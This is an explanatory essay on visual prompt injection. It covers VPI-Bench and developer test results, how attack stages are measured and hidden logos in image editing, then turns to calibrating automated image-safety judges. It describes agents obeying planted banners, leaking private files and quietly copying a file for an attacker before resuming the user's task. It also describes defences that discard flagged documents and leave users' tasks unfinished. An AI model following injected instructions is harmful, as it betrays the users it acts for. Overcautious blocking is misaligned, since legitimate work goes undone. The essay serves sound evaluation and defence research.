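So far, the attacker has been the user. A visual injection, such as the shop owner's banner about the blue kettle, succeeds if three conditions hold:

1. Someone other than the user or the developer controls the content.
2. The model takes the content in as an image, for example as a photograph or a screenshot.
3. The model follows the content as a command, against the user's wishes.

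Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers the wider category of prompt injection, which includes instructions in emails and shared documents. It describes a successful attack in much the same way, as one where the model follows a malicious instruction "as if it had come from the user".

### Whose instruction it is

The third condition is the hardest to apply, because models have to follow many of the instructions they find in pictures.

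Suppose a user photographs a council's car park sign, which tells drivers to pay four euros through an app, and asks a computer-use agent to do what it says. The agent obeys instructions it reads in an image, but this is not an injection, because the user authorised it to follow the sign. If the sign also invites drivers to join a mailing list, an agent that signs the user up has probably exceeded that authority. The case is harder if a swindler has pasted a different payment address over the council's, because the user asked the agent to follow the sign but believed that all of it came from the council. Testers who use such a case should decide beforehand whether to count it as an injection or as ordinary fraud against the user.

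An image can also contain instructions that nobody planted to mislead a model, such as the words "sign here" next to an empty line on a form. If the user asks the agent to complete and return the form, the words show where the signature belongs, although a careful agent would still ask before committing the user to anything. If the user asks only for a summary, signing the form would be a serious mistake. That mistake would be an error rather than the result of an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

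Web pages contain many legitimate instructions. An agent asked to find the cheapest kettle, including delivery, has to follow a shop page's instruction to "Enter your postcode to see delivery prices". A banner on the same page tells AI assistants to enter the customer's postcode in a prize draw. Both instructions come from the shop owner and ask for the same postcode, but only the first helps with the user's request.

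Each of these cases depends on whether the user authorized the instruction, either by asking the model to follow it or by making a request that requires it. The wording alone can't show this. A filter that looked for commands would flag the form and the delivery prices but miss a banner stating that assistants always choose the blue kettle. A judge therefore needs to know the user's request and where the instruction came from, as well as what the picture says.

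### From a labelled apple to screenshots

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple and showed it to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The experiment showed that a model could give more weight to a written word than to the object underneath it, although the label was not an instruction and CLIP could not have carried one out.

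Vision-language models can follow instructions as well as recognise words, so researchers began to look for images that would make a model produce text chosen by the attacker. Once models were used as agents, a planted instruction could also cause an action. In *VPI-BENCH*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain that much early research on web agents hid instructions in a page's HTML, the code behind the page, where they have no effect on agents that work only from screenshots. In 2024, other researchers showed that pop-ups could mislead computer-use agents, but they measured only whether the agent clicked them, not what happened to the user's files or messages afterwards.

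### What a test scenario varies

Visual injection scenarios vary in four main ways. The instruction can sit in an advertisement, an email or a chat message, and the agent can come across it at the start of its task or near the end. The instruction can be obvious to a person, hard to notice, or unrecognisable as an instruction. The requested action can be anything from making a recommendation to deleting a file. The agent may be limited to answering questions, allowed to click and type in a browser, or given access to everything on the computer.

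How much harm is possible depends largely on what the instruction asks for and what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, since an attacker can then get the model to send that data out.

A planted instruction needs to be hidden from people only if someone is watching the screen. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that most people would easily spot the instructions in their tests, but they assume that the user has handed over the task and is not watching.

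Rewording an instruction adds much less variety than changing one of these variables. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on text agents. Researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. On 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable, new attacks hijacked the first copy up to 19 times and the second up to 11 times. The copy trained on more attacks was hijacked more often in three of the four setups. The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept repeating a few tricks in different words. Rewording the kettle banner many times would likewise add little to a test of the original.

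### VPI-Bench

VPI-Bench, the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, has 306 cases on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each case combines a harmless request from the user, a page with a planted instruction, and an isolated computer or test account containing whatever the instruction refers to, such as a file of invented bank details. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in a chat message or email on the other two platforms. In 24.5 per cent of the cases the instruction is to take an unauthorised action, such as changing a file, in 20.6 per cent it is to provide private information, and in the rest it is to do both.

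The researchers tested computer-use agents, which had full access to the machine, and browser agents, which were limited to the web and read a page's HTML as well as seeing how it looked. Three language models used each run's log to decide, by majority vote, whether the agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. The votes matched human verdicts in 98 per cent of cases for attempts and 95 per cent for completion.

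Each cell in the table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent attempted the planted task, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
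| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 100 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
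| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100 / 79.0 | 100 / 75.4 | 100 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

Cao and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of up to 51 per cent for computer-use agents and up to 100 per cent for browser agents. Each figure is the highest rate for a single model on a single platform. The 51 per cent comes from Messenger, which has only 23 of the 306 cases, and those 23 are split between the two kinds of agent.

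The planted instruction was also in the HTML, so the 100 per cent is not a purely visual result. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that can't read screenshots, still completed at least 75 per cent of the planted tasks on the three sites with pop-ups. For browser agents, VPI-Bench therefore measures injection through the web page, whether the agent sees the instruction or reads it in the HTML.

The table lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 as both a browser agent and a computer-use agent. The computer-use agent was much safer on the pop-up sites but did worse on Messenger. Cao and colleagues credit the pop-up result to the defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use system. That is plausible, but the two kinds of agent were also tested on different cases and had different views of the page, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the defences.

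Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 96.67 per cent of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.67 per cent when the user asked for a summary. The planted instruction had no authority in either case, but it was more similar to a request that already involved sending messages, so the model may have treated a plausible next step as a permitted one. This may also explain the low rates for computer-use agents on the BBC site, where the user wanted only a summary of the day's news. Cao and colleagues add that pop-ups are unusual there and may have looked less credible.

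Moving the instruction to a later point in the task did not make the agents safe. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable when the instruction came late, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it came early. A warning in the system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others.

### Newer tests, with and without safeguards

The models in VPI-Bench are now old, and simple visual injections work less well on their successors. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried earlier methods on current commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user had given the model a clear, unrelated task, and the attacker could change only the picture. Attacks that wrote an ordinary command on the picture succeeded at most 18 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to treat words in a picture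 as information rather than instructions. Their own attack, which adapts to the target's replies, succeeded at least 47 per cent of the time against every commercial model they tested.

Most of the published results with safeguards come from the developers. Anthropic tested browser agents with an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The older safeguards barely lowered the success rate, so a rate reported "with safeguards" means little unless the developer describes the safeguards.

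An attack's success also depends on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

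The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for two kinds of safeguard. Probes flag anything that looks like an injected instruction in material from web pages and other tools before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, which it had also trained on. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason at length before acting.

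| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 29.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 5.11 | 31.5 | 0.08 |

Claude Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Opus 5 in computer use but far less robust in the browser, where Sonnet 5 was the most robust model without safeguards. Results in one setting therefore don't reliably predict results in another. The effect of extended reasoning also varied. Turning it off raised the rate for Sonnet 5 in computer use from 2.25 to 6.04 per cent, but lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5 to 17.8 per cent.

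Anthropic ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, which always uses probes. The column without safeguards therefore describes a configuration that no customer has, and the auto mode column describes the safest one. The browser results do not cover customers who leave auto mode off and have only the probes. The browser attacks reached the model through either screenshots or page text, so the computer-use columns are closer to a test of visual injection.

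The Decoder reported the zeros under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It also noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. No successes in 129 environments is a very good result, but that result would not be surprising even if attacks could succeed in 1 per cent of comparable environments. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

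Anthropic compared its models with other developers' on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's American counterpart and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, which cover coding and other tools as well as graphical interfaces. The test used 1,130 attacks that outsiders had found in a Gray Swan competition and that worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran the test and reported the scores itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

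OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 also combine visual and textual attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, in which the instruction is in an email, web page, file or other material from a tool, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average. Visual injections are indirect attacks, and a single rate for direct and indirect attacks would have understated how often the indirect ones succeed.

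### Seen, adopted, attempted, carried out

An injection has to get through four stages: the planted instruction must appear in an image the model receives, and the model must adopt it as a goal, attempt it and carry it out. Suppose an agent visits the kettle shop 20 times to buy the cheapest kettle, and a banner tells it to buy the blue one, which costs more. The banner appears in the agent's screenshots on 16 visits. On 12 of these, the agent's written plan includes buying the blue kettle. It puts the blue kettle in the basket on 8 visits, and the order goes through on 4.

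For the same agent on the same 20 visits, the success rate is 20 per cent if testers divide completed orders by all visits, and 25 per cent if they count only the visits on which the agent saw the banner. Among those visits, the rate is 50 per cent if an attempt counts as success, and 75 per cent if a plan does.

When developers calculate attack success rates, they do not always count the same attempts as an outside researcher would. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.5 counted only attacks that the model had encountered, and its browser test of Opus 5 used environments where the model always sees the attack. This is the right way to measure how a model reacts to an injection, but it would overstate the risk to users whose agents often don't scroll down far enough to see one.

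Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the later stages separately in *AgentHijack*. They used optimised pictures that contain no readable command but can make a particular open model write one. They tested five agents on 120 cases each, covering every combination of 15 harmful goals, two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks. The table shows how often the attacker's command appeared in the model's output, how often the agent's software recognised it as an action, and how often it had the intended effect on the computer.

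| Model | In the output (%) | Recognised as an action (%) | Carried out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| All five | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

UI-TARS looks like the most vulnerable model in the first column and the safest in the last because it wrote the attacker's command every time but then clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Cao and colleagues also found that UI-TARS was susceptible to injections but not capable enough to complete the planted tasks. A low completion rate can therefore result from an agent's limited general skills, and may rise when the developer improves them.

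Testers can check whether a banner was in a screenshot or whether a file is gone, but they can only infer a model's goal from what it writes, and writing a command is not quite the same as adopting a goal. When Liu and colleagues moved one of the pictures to other positions on the page, the model stopped writing the command. This attack also requires control over the page and access to the model, whereas anybody can send an email with a legible instruction.

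Counting only fully completed tasks can understate harm when a planted instruction has several parts. VPI-Bench did not count a case as a success when the agent uploaded a private file but failed to delete the original, even though the attacker had obtained the file.

Safeguards act at different stages, which affects what an attack success rate measured with them can show. A probe is meant to stop the model from adopting the injected instruction. A classifier on outgoing actions, or a rule that a person must approve every deletion, lets the model attempt the action but stops it from being completed. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checked whether each injection had achieved its effect, so the success rates of zero with auto mode do not show how often Opus 5 tried to follow one. Developers also need to know how often the model tries, because the classifier will sometimes fail.

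### The user's own task

If testers measure only whether the attack succeeds, an agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious page gets a perfect score, even though it doesn't finish the user's task. For example, if the user asks for the cheapest kettle and a page tells the agent to buy the blue one, this agent buys neither.

Help Net Security describes a defence for text agents that behaved similarly. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. In one test under attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a rival method, PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19 per cent of the time. PIPETTE trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request, which is close to checking whose authority an instruction has. Without an attack, an agent trained this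 way finished 64.95 per cent of its tasks, up from 61.86 per cent before training. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable.

Scoring only the user's task would be just as misleading. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file to where the attacker wanted it, and then went back to installing the software the user had requested. The user would have found the software installed and had little reason to suspect anything.

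Testers therefore need both scores for every run, and they should also score the user's task in comparison runs without the planted instruction. If an agent finishes 60 per cent of its tasks on clean pages but 20 per cent on pages with a planted instruction, the attack has disrupted its work even if the agent never followed the instruction.

### Injection into image editing

An image-editing model also reads pictures that may come from someone other than the user. A user might download a photograph, or generate one with a free service, and then ask a different model to edit it. A model that follows the user's marks on a picture could presumably also follow marks left by a previous owner. This would be a visual injection that affects the image a model produces instead of an action it takes.

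Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, tested a subtler version with logos. They hid a nearly invisible logo in a picture and then had a model from Google or OpenAI edit the picture. The edit request did not mention the logo, but the logo often became clearly visible on an object in the new picture. On average, the attack succeeded in 44.4 per cent of cases in a scenario where the attacker runs an image service and adds the logo to its pictures, and in 32.2 per cent where the attacker distributes an image model that adds the logo by itself.

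As with the email tasks in VPI-Bench, the attack worked best when it suited the user's request. With a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, the editing model added the logo 45 per cent of the time when the user asked for a car, but only 4 per cent of the time when the user asked for a bag. An editing model might draw a Mercedes without any hint, so a test with a real brand needs to repeat the same edits on clean copies of the pictures. The researchers designed some of the study's six logos themselves, and a model is very unlikely to produce those by chance.

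This attack meets the third condition only loosely, because a logo is not a command. The editing model treats a trace in the picture as part of what the user wants, which is a weaker form of the same confusion about authority. The safety stack is unlikely to help, since a car with a logo breaks no content rule. The user may also wrongly blame the company behind the editing model, because the picture looked normal until that model edited it.

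Sun and colleagues found that hidden logos survived best in plain backgrounds. Their defence separates out the background and has a small model redraw it before the picture is edited. This stopped 87.4 per cent of the attacks through an image service and 92.3 per cent of those through a distributed model, and the edited pictures still matched the users' requests. The method would not suit a user who needs the original background, such as an estate agent brightening a photograph of a room.

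## Deciding whether an image breaks the rules

Every attack success rate depends on a verdict about each output. People can judge a few hundred pictures, but a test with many thousands needs an automated judge, whose mistakes affect the rate. In UniSAFE, for example, SEED-X's success rate varied widely with the choice of judge model.

### From a policy to a criterion

A content policy usually leaves some cases unclear. For example, a rule against purple umbrellas may not specify whether a mauve umbrella counts, or a white one under a purple neon sign. A scoring criterion settles these cases before the test begins.

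*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) describes a method that rewrites subjective rules as objective ones and has a vision-language model check an image against one rule at a time. According to the paper, giving the model the whole policy and asking for a verdict isn't enough. A ban on "garish" umbrellas, for instance, might become a ban on umbrellas with more than half of the canopy purple. With an open model as the judge, the method found 95.9 per cent of the unsafe images in its test, and 94.8 per cent of all its verdicts were correct.

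Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at White Circle, which sells AI safety software, developed the criteria in *RISE* by trial and error. For each category of forbidden content, they wrote a strict criterion based on the policy, tried it in small runs and looked at the pictures the judge model had wrongly flagged. They then revised the criterion and froze it so that they could not adjust it later to get a more convenient result. The judge receives the criterion and a picture, and returns a score from 0 to 1 with a short reason. A score of 0.7 or more counts as a flag.

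A criterion must also cover failed attempts. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (Rashid and Dasu, 2026) used a judge to assess text answers about pictures. Its rubric counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives the attacker something useful. Refusals, vague remarks, incoherent answers and answers that misread the picture all count as safe. Without such a rule, a judge might count a blurred or irrelevant result as a successful attack just because the model did not refuse.

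### Precision, recall and kappa

Researchers check an automated judge by having people label a set of pictures and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. For example, people might find purple umbrellas in 20 of 100 pictures, while the judge flags 25.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple umbrella | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No purple umbrella | 10 | 70 | 80 |
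| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 25 flagged pictures, 15 are real violations, so precision is 0.60. The judge flags 15 of the 20 real violations, so recall is 0.75. Statisticians also call recall "sensitivity" and pair it with specificity, the share of permitted pictures that the judge passes. The judge passes 70 of the 80 permitted pictures, so specificity is 0.875.

The judge agrees with the human labels on 85 pictures. That sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80 and be useless. Kappa corrects for this. People call 20 per cent of the pictures violations and the judge flags 25 per cent, so if the two were unrelated, they would agree on a violation 5 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.25) and on a permitted picture 60 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.75). Chance alone would therefore produce 65 per cent agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most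 there could be:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. The same calculation measures agreement between two people, and a version called Fleiss' kappa covers three or more.

### How good are the usual judges?

Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,300 generated images, mostly from commercial products. Raters labelled each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only the explicit label counted as a violation, so flagging a borderline image counted as an error by the judge.

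The researchers focused on female nudity, which all the products prohibit. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, which applied their criterion, with detectors from earlier research, including the open-source nudity detector NudeNet and the open vision-language model InternVL2. Each cell in the last three columns gives precision, then recall.

| Product | Violations / images | Gemini 2.5 Flash | NudeNet | InternVL2 |
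|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 / 189 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.79 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 / 64 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.95 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 / 87 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.95 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 / 164 | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.88 |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 / 258 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.83 |

On images from DALL·E 3, NudeNet and Gemini have the same precision, but NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 violations. NudeNet flagged only about six images, four of them correctly, so its precision could easily have been much higher or lower. InternVL2 found most of the violations, but about two thirds of the images it flagged were not explicit violations.

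Gemini's results depend on the threshold. On a related set of 582 images, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but reduced recall from 0.84 to 0.39. For the DALL·E 3 images, recall fell from 0.77 to 0.09. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, found only 30 per cent of the violations at 0.7, so newer models are not necessarily better judges at the same threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each left more than 200 images unscored because they refused or returned errors. Testers who change the judge therefore need to check the new one against human labels.

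Random variation between runs seems to be a smaller problem. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), two judge models assessed 400 cases three times in each of several configurations, and the standard deviation of precision and recall was at most 0.03.

### Rescoring earlier attacks

Papers on attacks against DALL·E 3 have reported success rates of up to 31.33 per cent for a method called RPG-RT and 85.71 per cent for one called FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to find out how high these rates would be if a better judge assessed the images.

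The researchers ran RPG-RT's public code against DALL·E 3 with 33 prompts. Judged by NudeNet, the attack succeeded on 17 of them, or 52 per cent. The calibrated judge, which was Gemini with a criterion and threshold the researchers had checked against human labels, found three violating images from 990 calls to DALL·E 3, or 0.3 per cent. The first figure is a share of prompts and the second a share of calls. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so the calibrated judge's success rate per prompt is at most 9 per cent, compared with NudeNet's 52.

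The evidence on FGPI is weaker because its developers had released no usable code or data. Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version from the published description and tested it on an open image model combined with OpenAI's moderation tool. With lenient moderation, their version succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to a judge like the original one, but on only 5 according to the calibrated judge. With strict moderation, it never succeeded. They could not rescore the original 85.71 per cent result because they did not have the images behind it. They acknowledge that their versions of earlier methods may not perform as well as the originals.

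A third method had a success rate of 100 per cent when scored by the classifier it had trained against, but 0 per cent when scored by the calibrated judge. All three methods train an attacker on a judge's verdicts, so the attacker can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of eliciting images that break the rules. Training RPG-RT on the calibrated judge's verdicts raised its success rate on DALL·E 3 only from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

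Some drops in success rate happen because the product is better protected, not because the judge is poor. Three other methods had succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of prompts in Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests on older open models. On DALL·E 3 they scored zero, according to both the methods' own judges and human reviewers.

### RISE's own success rates

White Circle also used the judge to guide its own automated attacker. The attacker first searched for ways past each product's safeguards, then reused the best ones. Each prompt produced up to three images and counted as a success if at least one broke the rules. The table compares the judge's count with the number people confirmed.

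| Product | Stage | Flagged by the judge (% of prompts) | Confirmed by people (% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.84 | 5.16 |
| DALL·E 3 | Reuse | 24.44 | 13.33 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.28 | 5.72 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Reuse | 15.80 | 9.47 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.32 | 1.52 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Reuse | 5.06 | 3.27 |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 46.10 | 40.1 |

Human review more than halved the rate for the DALL·E 3 search. The review could not add violations that the judge had missed, so the true rates may be higher than those in the last column. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these figures.

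The researchers could not review every image flagged for graphic violence, self-injury, hate or suicide because there were too many. They instead multiplied most of the flagged rates by the judge's precision on a labelled sample. For hate on DALL·E 3, a flagged rate of 69.9 per cent and a precision of 0.47 gave an adjusted rate of 32.9 per cent. Some of these samples were small. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, one person labelled 60 images per run.

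The raters were members of the research team, so they knew what the study was meant to show. They also had a commercial interest in the result, because White Circle benefits if commercial products look vulnerable and rival attacks look weak. The company's website, *Control AI Safety*, advertises automated adversarial testing and guardrails, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had raised 11 million dollars. White Circle plans to publish its code and three of its five criteria but is withholding the unsafe images, so outsiders will be able to repeat the method but not check the labels. The exact success rates are therefore less certain than the finding that NudeNet misses most violations on DALL·E 3, which is probably correct because modest labelling errors could not account for such a large gap.

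### Correcting the judge's count

If testers know a judge's precision and recall, they can try to estimate the real number of violations from the number of flags. Suppose the calibrated judge flags 100 of 1,000 pictures from DALL·E 3. At a precision of 0.67, 67 of these are real violations. At a recall of 0.70, those 67 are 70 per cent of all violations, so the total is 67 / 0.70, or about 96.

The two corrections nearly cancel out because the judge flagged about as many images in the labelled set (roughly 55) as there were violations (53). The calculation assumes that the ratio of violations to flags is the same in the new images, and that assumption fails when the mix of images changes.

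Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 pictures are violations, compared with 28 per cent in the labelled set, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as before. It finds 14 of the 20. The published figures imply that it also wrongly flags about 13.2 per cent of permitted pictures, or about 130. Precision therefore falls from 0.67 to about 0.10. A tester who applied the old precision and recall to these 144 flags would estimate 138 violations instead of 20.

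Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses sensitivity and specificity instead of precision:

estimated violation rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the flags that would occur if every picture were permitted. The denominator corrects for missed violations and for the false alarms that the numerator overcounts. For 144 flags in 1,000 pictures, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.868, the formula gives about 21 violations, close to the true 20. It works because changing the number of violations does not by itself change how often the judge flags each kind of picture. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in an experiment with text, where varying the share of positive cases in the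 labelled set left the formula's average error below 0.007.

For the original 100 flags in 1,000, however, the same formula gives about minus 56 violations. At a specificity of 0.868, false alarms alone would produce about 130 flags, more than the judge raised. A likely reason is that the researchers deliberately added extra images with high judge scores to the labelled set to study difficult cases. Permitted images with high scores are false alarms, so the sample exaggerates how often these occur. It also exaggerates recall, because violations that the judge missed have low scores and are underrepresented. The corrected total of 96 relies on the same recall, so it has this problem too.

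### Different pictures, different errors

The formula also fails if the new pictures are of a different kind, for example because they come from another product. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because the formula divides by J, a small J turns small errors into large ones.

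RISE's figures imply that NudeNet's J is just under 0.5 on Leonardo.ai but only about 0.06 on DALL·E 3. If a tester used NudeNet's error rates on Leonardo.ai to correct its results for DALL·E 3, the corrected violation rate would be below zero, even though people found 53 violations in that set.

Comparisons between models are particularly vulnerable to judging errors. In one of Fiedler's experiments, two language models answered biology questions and a judge model marked the answers. The judge's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence. An image test that compares two products therefore needs human labels for both.

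The safest approach is to label a random sample from the test itself. Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 pictures and find 6 violations. If the judge flags 12 of those 100 but only 10 per cent of the rest, the sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious pictures than the whole test, so the estimate should be slightly below 6 per cent. PPI++, another correction that Fiedler examined, makes this adjustment and sets its size to reduce random error. In his simulations, it remained reliable even when the judge was poor.

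Evaluators still need many labels. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled cases. That might be enough to distinguish a rate of 20 per cent from one of 40 per cent, but not to measure a rate of 1.5 per cent. For rates that low, people have to review every flagged picture, as White Circle did for nudity.

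### What agreement with people can hide

Some researchers validate a judge with a single figure, its rate of agreement with human labels. For their comparison of unified models with Stable Diffusion, Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 randomly chosen images as safe or unsafe. The raters reached a kappa of 0.786 and settled their disagreements by discussion. On the same images, the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion agreed with the human labels 59.0 per cent of the time, a classifier from the earlier study Unsafe Diffusion 73.5 per cent, and OpenAI's moderation tool 89.2 per cent.

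The comparison gave Leng and colleagues good reason to choose OpenAI's tool, but agreement alone doesn't show whether a classifier's mistakes are false alarms or missed violations, or how well the tool would work on other material. In the researchers' other study, the same tool missed most of the hateful stories in joined-up comic strips.

Rashid and Dasu published more detail about their judge of text answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three people assessed 375 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the model. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on 91.73 per cent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.82. Its precision was 94.85 per cent and its recall 92.08 per cent. It wrongly flagged 12 safe answers and missed 19 unsafe ones. Because these errors largely cancelled out, the attack success rate was similar whether based on the judge's verdicts (62.1 per cent) or the human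 ones (64.0 per cent).

This judge's task was easier than that of the judges in RISE, because it had a detailed rubric and nearly two thirds of the answers were unsafe. If only 2 per cent of the answers were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 17 per cent. The strong correlation between human and automated scores in FVH-Bench is limited in a similar way, since every request in that benchmark was harmful.

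### When people disagree

All these checks use human labels as the correct answer, but people often disagree about pictures. In RISE, agreement between raters (kappa) on nudity was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the product. On DALL·E 3 images, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. If raters often disagree about what is hateful, a judge cannot match all of them, and its low precision may partly reflect uncertain labels.

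Poor instructions are one possible cause. White Circle's raters received the three labels but no detailed rubric or examples, while the judge model had a carefully revised criterion. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore arise because it and the raters applied different rules. Choi and colleagues' raters, who practised together and wrote guidelines, reached 0.84 when they checked political fakes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because those raters answered more specific questions and White Circle's could also disagree about a borderline category. Still, the difference suggests that better instructions would help.

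Raters who understand the rule the same way can also disagree because they lack context, as with the red puddle on the kitchen floor. Kharlapenko and colleagues mention similar pictures in which nearby objects suggest a harmless explanation. Some raters may miss those objects. If the answer depends on the request or an earlier message, testers can show that text too, as long as the rule lets raters consider context.

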